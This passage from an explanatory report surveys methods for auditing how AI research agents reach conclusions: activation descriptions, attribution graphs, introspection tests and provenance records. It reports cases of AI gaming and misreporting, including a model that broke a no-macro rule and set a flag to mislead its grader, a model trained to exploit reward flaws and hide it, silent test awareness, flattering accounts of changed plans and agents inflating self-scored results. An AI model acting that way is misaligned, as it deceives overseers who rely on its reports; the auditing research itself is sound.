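| Before a wrong answer | 14% | 1% | 21% | 0% |

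One of the best descriptions, from a problem about the slope of a line, contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Such cases were rare, and the researchers concluded that the descriptions may sometimes reveal unwritten reasoning but definitely don't do so reliably. An auditor would be most interested in the wrong answers, but of Gemma's 763 wrong answers on the full set, only two came with a description of a mistake that plausibly explained the answer.

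Even the good descriptions may not come from the model's reasoning. A verbalizer is a language model, so if it can infer the likely problem and answer from the activation, it can invent a plausible method that connects them. To test whether reconstruction error would reveal such inventions, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write descriptions from the problem statement alone. The best of ten invented descriptions let the reconstructor rebuild the activation as well as the real one did. A single invented description usually did worse, so the real ones probably contain some additional information, but a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that a description reports what the model did.

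The reconstructions also lacked detail. The researchers varied only the price in a problem about cans of soup. For all three models, the average activation for that problem would have given a smaller error than the autoencoder's reconstruction. If an autoencoder can't reliably represent a change in the price of soup, it probably can't represent a change in the number of patients in experiment C either.

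One of Gemma's two explained mistakes was on a problem that asked for the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of these. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and changed the activation to match, Gemma gave the right answer. But similar changes based on other problems' descriptions also corrected the mistake 17% of the time, and Claude Opus easily guessed the mistake without the description. The explanation may well be right, but this correction is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

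These models may do little reasoning without writing it down, in which case there was little hidden reasoning for the descriptions to include. The test also didn't cover the autoencoders that Anthropic trained for Claude, which may be better.

### Attribution graphs and the rigged calculator

Because a description can be invented, researchers check important ones with another method, such as attribution graphs. These graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace how parts of the model's activations contribute to a particular output.

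The method first breaks the activations down into features, which are directions that tend to be active for something recognisable, such as numbers that end in 91. A separate network learns these features from a large amount of text. For a given output, researchers then estimate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. If *f*ᵢ is the strength of an earlier feature and *f*ⱼ that of a later one, the estimate is

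contribution of *i* to *j* = *f*ᵢ × ∂*f*ⱼ/∂*f*ᵢ.

Researchers remove the weak links to get a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. They can test it by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether the later features and the answer change as the diagram predicts. Researchers later used such a diagram to find the steps a model uses to determine whether the next word still fits on a line. People or other models still have to interpret each feature, and the features can miss parts of the model's computation.

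Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph in a case that closely resembles an agent weighing conflicting evidence. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

An execution log would show that Claude received 492 and reported 491, but not where 491 came from. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude worked out the answer while reading the problem, then relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The attribution graph supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool call. Both the earlier answer and the tool result contributed to the final answer, but the earlier answer contributed more.

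The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. This reading seems reasonable, but the graph supports only the claim about where the answer came from.

In the treatment example, the same method might show whether features from experiment C contributed to "80", and how much compared with those from A and B. But the arithmetic case was a short exchange with two pieces of evidence, one correct answer and a conflict that the researchers had set up. The graph also doesn't explain why Claude relied more on its own calculation. Claude may have had a good reason, such as the simplicity of the problem, or it may favor its own calculation even when the tool is right.

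### Uses in real audits

Autoencoders have helped people audit models before release, even though the individual descriptions they produce are unreliable. An auditor can treat a description as a lead and look for evidence elsewhere.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, sometimes answered English messages in other languages. One user mentioned vodka and got a reply in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and when the researchers replaced it with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. Although the researchers started from the model's activations, anyone with access to the training data can check their explanation there.

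Another case is closer to what an auditor of research might face. Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to complete a task without macros (reusable blocks of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its script that set the variable "No_macro_used" to true. It gave no reason for this in its written output. The descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. A human reader might have suspected the same from the script alone, but the descriptions showed the auditors where to look.

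In a more controlled test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores a model's answers. The model had also learned to hide this. Agents with an autoencoder could find the cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, without access to its training data. The researchers hadn't reliably seen agents do this with earlier tools. The autoencoder mainly helped the agents connect a habit to its cause, and didn't help them find significantly more habits.

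The researchers also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and checked whether any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, at least one description did so in more than 5% of responses. On seven of those 10 sets, the model never mentioned being evaluated in its written responses. Such references became more frequent when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and less frequent when they weakened it.

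On one test, however, the descriptions showed this awareness less often than the model's own text did. Even tokens right next to a written remark about being tested had descriptions that didn't mention it. An auditor therefore can't conclude that an agent ignored experiment C just because the descriptions of its activations never mention the experiment.

Gurnee and colleagues report similar uses for the J-space. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared there during safety tests, and when the researchers removed these words, some models showed harmful tendencies that were otherwise hidden. This shows that the words affected the models' behavior.

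### Asking the model about its own states

An auditor could also ask the agent why it discounted experiment C. The agent might base its answer on the visible text, as any reader could, or make it up. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that test whether a model's self-reports can depend on its internal states.

The researchers set four conditions for a report to count as introspection. It has to be accurate. It has to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. That dependence has to run through the model's activations, not through text the model has already written. The model also has to represent internally that it is in that state, and not just have an impulse to say a certain word. The researchers have only indirect evidence for this last condition.

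In the main experiment, the researchers told a model that they might insert a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. They made the vector for a concept such as text in capital letters by subtracting the activations for an ordinary text from those for a text in capitals. When they inserted these vectors at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Without an inserted vector, none of the publicly released models reported an inserted thought in 100 trials. The models often added that the thought felt intense or out of place, but the researchers warn that these details may be invented.

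In another experiment, the researchers wrote "bread" as the model's reply, though it made no sense in the conversation, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model said it was an accident. When the researchers repeated the exchange but inserted the vector for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so the model must have based its answer partly on its earlier activations.

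This is evidence that a model can consult its earlier states, but it also shows that doing so can lead it to a false answer. The model hadn't chosen the word "bread" in either case. Similarly, an agent that claims it always meant to exclude the older patients could be reporting a trace of an earlier intention, even if something else led it to exclude them.

Explaining why it discounted C would be harder for a research agent than noticing a single inserted concept. By the time it has written its report, its context is full of text from which it can infer a sensible reason, and an answer inferred that way would fail the third condition. Compaction may also have removed the passages about C, along with their activations. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the most capable of them generally did best, so newer models may report their states more reliably.

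### From one answer to a long run

None of these studies gives a validated account of how an agent weighed conflicting evidence over a long run. The rigged calculator experiment comes closest, but it covers only one conflict in one short exchange.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At 500 tokens per description, describing a 100,000-token run would take 50 million tokens for a single layer. An auditor could examine only a few positions, such as the end of each experiment's results and the token before "80". But the agent may have formed its view of C elsewhere, for instance while planning the next experiment.

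An attribution graph covers one particular output, so a long run would need many graphs. Suppose C made the agent less confident at one step, the agent then wrote a more cautious note, and the note later influenced the report. The graph for "80" might lead back only to the note. The auditor would have to make another graph for the note, and perhaps others for the decisions in between. Each graph is an approximation, so errors could build up across graphs.

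The auditor would also need a way to check whether the finished account was right. Nobody knows the true weights that an ordinary agent gave to A, B and C, so the auditor can't compare the account with them directly. Researchers could instead use the account to make predictions and test those. For example, if the activations suggest that the agent counted C against the treatment, re-running the agent without C should raise its estimate. Researchers could repeat this test for many runs and measure how often the predictions were correct.

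Researchers could also test the methods on models whose internal steps are known. Belay built some for a different purpose, with an architecture that forces every answer to pass through *z*₂ and *z*₃. In one example, *z*₂ is 4, *z*₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. When Belay changed *z*₂ to 12, *z*₃ became 13, but the answer was still 5. Two different calculations gave the same answer, and software had recorded which was which. Researchers could score a method for reading activations on whether it tells such pairs apart. However, these models do only one small calculation, and Belay had to design them around it. A research agent that reads three experiments and writes "probably works, 80%" has no fixed place in its network where the weight it gave to C must appear.

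## Recording evidence and reasons while the agent works

A developer can ask an agent to write down its evidence and reasons during the run, so that nobody has to search for them in its activations afterwards. Several groups have proposed formats for this. Some formats mainly record reasons, such as why the agent looked at experiment C and how it interpreted the result. Others mainly record claims and link each statement in the final report to the measurements behind it.

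### The Agent Execution Record

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a set of files called the Agent Execution Record. The first file lists who or what started the run, the versions of the model and prompt, and the retrieved passages that entered the context. At every step, the agent records its intent, its observation (what it takes a result to mean) and its inference (how that changes its strategy). When the agent changes its plan, it saves a new version with a pointer to the step that caused the change. At the end, it writes a verdict with a confidence score, the supporting steps and the alternatives it rejected.

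For agent 2 in the treatment example, which counts only experiment A, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan, version 1 | Get A, B and C, then combine all three |
| Step 2, intent | Check whether B confirms A |
| Step 2, observation | B lists the same patients as A |
| Step 2, inference | Don't count B separately |
| Step 3, intent | Check whether C also shows a benefit |
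| Step 3, observation | C contradicts A, but its instrument failed calibration |
| Step 3, inference | Leave C out |
| Plan, version 2 | Base the estimate on A alone (cause: step 3) |
| Verdict | Probably works, confidence 0.80, supported by step 1 |

If these entries are accurate, a doctor can learn from them why the agent looked at C, what it concluded and when it changed its plan. The doctor can also predict that the figure would stay at 80% if someone withdrew C. Agent 1, which counts all three experiments, would reach the same verdict but leave a different record.

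The record lists the supporting steps but not how much each one counted, which is the detail the doctor most needs. For example, it might list A and B as support for Agent 1's verdict without showing that C had lowered the estimate from 94%, unless the agent happened to mention this in its own words.

Vispute and Kadam describe using these records for mock replay, in which a different model receives the recorded tool results and reasons about them afresh. Software then compares the two models' observations, inferences and verdicts. A laboratory could use this to check whether a newer model would also have discarded C.

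Oracle is running an early version with an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. Vispute and Kadam have not yet published an evaluation. They plan to have experts judge whether the stated intents are correct in 50 randomly chosen steps, and to check whether experts agree more often with verdicts that have high confidence scores. They estimate that a ten-step record would need 25 to 130 KB, compared with about 560 KB for ordinary saved states, but the estimate comes from a made-up example.

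### TRACE

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes keeping a record for each claim instead of each step. It also bars the agent from making any lasting change, such as saving a memory or approving a plan, without a record that contains a verdict. An agent would need such a record before writing "about 80%" in its notes. If compaction later removed the experiments from its context, the agent could still look up what the figure was based on.

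The fields cover the type of claim, the evidence, the unstated assumptions that connect the two, possible objections and anything that is missing. For the treatment, a cautious agent might write:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The treatment works |
| Type | Causal: what happens if doctors give it |
| Evidence | A and B favour it, C contradicts them |
| Assumption | A and B are independent experiments |
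| Objection | B may report the same patients as A |
| Missing | Patient lists for A and B, calibration record for C |
| Status | Defer |
| Repair | Get these documents and assess the claim again |

An auditor could learn from this record what has to be settled before anyone relies on the 80%. Depending on the two missing facts, the correct figure could be anywhere from 50% to 94%. Once the documents arrive, the agent adds a revised record and leaves the old one in place, so the auditor can see what changed and why.

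Chang and Chang illustrate the idea with a simulated flood. A forecasting model gives a rescue boat a 92% chance of success on one route, but other scores show that the forecast lies outside the conditions the model can handle. The record marks the decision as deferred and includes a request for a drone inspection. The drone finds debris, a revised record marks the route as rejected, and the controller sends the boat another way. The numbers are invented, and Chang and Chang leave a real test to future work. They do name in advance some results that would count against the design, such as finding that an agent whose memory depends on these records makes as many mistakes as an identical agent without them.

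They also propose two tests of whether a record is "faithful". Someone who has seen only the record should be able to reach the same verdict, and the verdict should change when an experimenter removes the decisive evidence. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness in the usual sense, because a record with good evidence could pass both tests even if the model had settled on its verdict for another reason.

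TRACE acknowledges a further limit of its automatic checks, which "verify field consistency, not field truth." An agent that invented the calibration failure in C could fill in every field consistently and pass.

### Claims tied to measurements

Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory propose making each claim in the agent's report a separate object with its own identifier, like a data file or a figure. An *evidence binding* connects the claim to the exact value it is based on, and can record why that value supports or weakens the claim. A verifier, which may be a script, a model or a person, then marks the claim as supported, unsupported, contradicted or in need of human review.

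Suppose the agent writes that C found no benefit in 31 patients. The records might be:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | "C found no benefit in 31 patients" |
| Evidence binding | Results table for C, number of patients: 38 |
| Verification | Contradicted, because the report gives 31 |
| Claim 2, which replaces claim 1 | "C found no benefit in 31 patients aged 70 or under" |
| Evidence binding | Output of the analysis script, number of patients: 31 |
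| Verification | Supported |

Claim 1 stays in the record after the correction, so an auditor can see that the agent at first failed to mention that it had excluded the older patients. The auditor can also list all unsupported claims, or trace a number to its source, without reading thousands of log entries. The binding identifies which file entry a number came from, which the claim checker described earlier had to guess.

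The claim that the treatment "probably works, 80%" is harder to bind to evidence because no measurement gives 80%. If the agent calculated the odds in a script, the script and its output can serve as evidence, and a verifier can repeat the calculation. If the agent based the figure on an overall impression, a verifier can confirm the results of A, B and C but would have to leave the figure itself for a person to judge.

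Yin and colleagues have not tested the format. They suggest measuring whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with it than with the best existing records. They think the hardest open question is how finely to divide the work into objects, since a record for every scratch file would make the important ones hard to find.

### Links between sources and claims

The designs so far treat disagreement between sources as one detail among many. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, make it a central part of the record. They represent a report as a graph that runs from sources through reasoning steps to claims. Each link has a label, such as *supports* or *contradicts*, and a *supports* link also has a strength between 0 and 1. Four measures then describe how easy the report is to audit:

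| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to their sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations in which the source supports the claim strongly enough |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of the conflicts between sources that the report discloses |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim |

In the treatment example, the graph would have *supports* links from A and B to the conclusion and a *contradicts* link from C. Suppose the report cites each experiment for its own result and then cites all three for the conclusion that the treatment probably works. C doesn't support that conclusion, so five of the six citations are sound and soundness is 0.83. The sources conflict in two places, A with C and B with C, and the report discloses both, so transparency is 1.

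If the agent leaves C out of the report, the four remaining citations are all sound, so soundness rises to 1 but transparency falls to 0. A developer who rewarded agents for soundness alone would encourage them to drop inconvenient evidence. The transparency score reflects the omission only if C is on the list of sources, so that list should come from the execution log, not from the agent.

Rasheed and colleagues give a worked example with four sources and three claims. A report without recorded reasoning steps scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency, while one with them scores 1 on all three. The example shows how the measures work, but it isn't evidence that the graph would improve a real agent's reports.

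These proposals build on PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. PROV describes the origin of a result in terms of entities, activities and agents. The results of experiment C are an entity, the analysis that used them is an activity, and the research agent is responsible for that activity. The report is another entity, and PROV can link it to the results it was derived from.

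Such a link doesn't show whether C supported or weakened the conclusion. Yin and colleagues explain how to convert their records to PROV, but warn that the evidence bindings and verification results need their own explicit fields to be preserved in the conversion. *From Agent Traces to Trust* also distinguishes influence from support. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. The survey found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests the whole chain of provenance, and few systems that protect their records against tampering.

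### Recorded reasons as self-reports

The main objection to recording reasons is that the agent writes them. The entry "leave C out because its instrument failed" may be a rationalisation, just as a chain of thought can omit a hint that changed the answer. Vispute and Kadam add that an agent may fill the fields with plausible but empty phrases, and that different models produce explanations in different styles, which makes comparisons harder. The same objection applies to the reasoning steps in Rasheed and colleagues' graph. It applies less to evidence bindings, because a script can compare a number in the report with the number in the file.

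An agent's stated reason for a change may not match the circumstances in which it made the change. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an agent that planned to combine two existing methods in a new way. Training ran into time limits after 1% of its steps, and the agent replaced the design with a simpler, standard method. It described the change as more efficient and in line with the latest research. If the software had saved each version of the plan with the step that caused the change, an auditor would have found the time limit next to the agent's flattering explanation.

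Recording reasons during the run gives some protection against hindsight, because an agent that records its view of C at step 3 can't base that entry on results that arrive at step 10. However, the agent may already favour a conclusion at step 3, and that preference could shape the entry. Keeping the record can also change the run. An agent that has to give a reason for excluding C may look at C more carefully, and it may read the entry at later steps and rely on it. Vispute and Kadam say that structured notes often improve an agent's answers, but they give no measurements.

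Vispute and Kadam reply that medicine and law also depend on self-reports. Doctors write case notes, judges write opinions, and other people use these records to audit decisions and improve practice. Vispute and Kadam would also compare the agent's notes with the independent log of its actions. In the treatment example, the log should show that agent 2 opened both patient lists before it wrote that B duplicates A. If the agent never opened them, the auditor has good reason to doubt the entry.

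Even when the notes match the log, the stated reason may not be why the agent changed its estimate. Agent 2 might have checked the instrument only to find a reason to exclude C. In the legal analogy, an appeal court examines whether a judge's stated reasons support the ruling, and doesn't usually try to establish what the judge was thinking. The analogy is therefore a good argument for recording reasons that others can evaluate, but a weaker one for treating them as an account of how the decision was made.

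### Discovery and justification

Perhaps we don't need an account of how the decision came about. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, how they defend it to others. He held that the theory of knowledge deals only with justification. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of the evidence for it, and they would still accept it if the story were false.

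The same argument applies to a research agent. Suppose the agent includes the data from A, B and C in its report and states that B duplicates A and that C's instrument failed. The doctor can check both statements and repeat the calculation. If the statements are true and the result is again 80%, the doctor has good reason to believe the figure, regardless of what happened in the network.

People may not know the origins of their own conclusions either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that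 people often explain their own behaviour much as an outside observer would, using general theories about what would be a plausible cause.

Science has made progress even though scientists probably have this weakness too. It relies on published methods, shared data and repeated experiments, so it seems unfair to reject an agent's result only because nobody can say exactly how the agent thought of it.

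Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that what people say while they work on a task is often more reliable than their later explanations. This is a reason to ask people for notes during the work, but it would take separate experiments to learn whether the claim also holds for language models.

A good justification doesn't show how the agent reached its conclusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that very different runs can have the same links between evidence and claims. Agent 2 might have examined B and C before it settled on 80%, or it might have started with 80% and then found sound reasons for it. By Reichenbach's argument, the doctor can ignore this difference as long as the report contains all the relevant evidence.

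### When the history of a result is part of the evidence

That condition fails when an agent tries many analyses and reports the best one. Suppose the treatment has no effect, and each analysis has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by accident. If the agent runs 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If an agent runs 20 analyses and reports only one, the report can describe that analysis correctly, with sound data and working code, and still mislead readers. They need to know about the other 19 to judge the result, so how the agent found it is part of its justification.

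This is a real possibility. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent's paper can go wrong by reporting results picked afterwards from many attempts. Luthra and colleagues, whose work on X-ray experiments is described below, cite a study in which agents had to improve scientific models and could score their own work. The agents inflated their results, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data.

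Discarded results cause the same problem. Suppose agent 1 also ran a fourth experiment, D, which counted against the treatment 4 to 1. Including D should lower its odds from 4 to 1 (80%) to even (50%). If it drops D and reports 80%, every statement it makes about A, B and C can still be true and well supported. Yin and colleagues therefore want the log to include rejected candidates and failed replications as separate events. The log can hide the contents of a confidential result, but it must still show that the result exists, because otherwise an auditor can't tell private evidence from missing evidence.

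In both cases, the missing history consists of the agent's actions, so a complete execution log can supply it. An early version of the agent's plan is also useful because it shows which analysis the agent planned before seeing the results, roughly as preregistration does for a clinical trial.

Judgements that take a lot of work to repeat are harder to check. If an agent has formed an impression from several hundred tissue images, a doctor can't review all of them for every patient, and so has to trust the agent's judgement as people trust an expert's. A record of past successes would help, but only if the new case resembles the old ones. For instance, an agent that had learned to recognise the hospital from the style of its images could do well for years and then fail at a new hospital. Someone who knew what the agent's judgements depended on could foresee this failure.

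### Decisions in an X-ray experiment

Physical experiments are often hard to repeat because time on large instruments is scarce and a measurement may alter the sample. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) studied agents in this setting. They reconstructed who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action and on what evidence, which they call decision-level provenance.

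One scientist worked with a team of agents at a synchrotron, a source of very bright X-rays, in Brookhaven, New York, for three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours. The agents controlled the instrument, analysed the scattering patterns from films of nanoparticles and chose where to measure next. A lead agent coordinated the others, and the scientist set the goals and could change them at any time.

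The software saved every message between the participants. An audit agent later picked out ideas, decisions, findings and corrections from the messages. It linked each decision to the ideas and evidence behind it and, where possible, to the resulting code changes. A link counted only if two of three model-based checkers accepted it.

One of these chains concerns the minimum distance between measurements. The agents had set it to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed in a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose positions found and corrected the fault in its code. Someone who looked only at the saved settings would have believed that the 0.01 mm minimum was in use.

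The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made 51–55% of the decisions about ideas that someone else had proposed. Between 44% and 52% of all decisions drew on another participant's ideas or evidence, and 59–68% of error corrections involved more than one participant. A final paper that credited the work to "the agents" or "the scientist" would leave out most of this.

Two models from a different developer confirmed 79–94% of the reconstructed chains they examined, and a human annotator confirmed 62–86%. When Luthra and colleagues counted only the chains that both models accepted, the share of decisions that drew on other decisions fell slightly, to 37–46%. The overall pattern therefore seems fairly robust, but any single link could be wrong. All three experiments also involved the same scientist, instrument and agent software.

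The agents did not fill in special fields for their reasons, so the study is some evidence against Vispute and Kadam's view that reasons extracted afterwards are too fragile to compare. But the conditions were favourable, because the participants had to explain themselves to each other, which put many of their reasons into the messages. Luthra and colleagues mention another study that tried to reconstruct decisions from microscope traces and couldn't fully recover the reasons behind them.

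Even here, the audit covers only what the participants wrote. If the lead agent adopted an idea after a colleague presented a finding, the audit can't show whether the agent would have adopted the idea without that finding.

### Legal duties to keep logs

European law will soon require logs for some AI systems, though it doesn't require them to include reasons. Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Companies that provide or use such systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

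The Act exempts AI systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development, so an agent made for a university laboratory would probably fall outside it. A general-purpose agent isn't exempt merely because scientists use it, but most research tasks wouldn't make it high-risk. An agent sold to help doctors choose treatments could well be high-risk.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A company could meet the logging requirement by recording when its agent retrieved experiment C and what the agent reported, without explaining how C affected the 80%.
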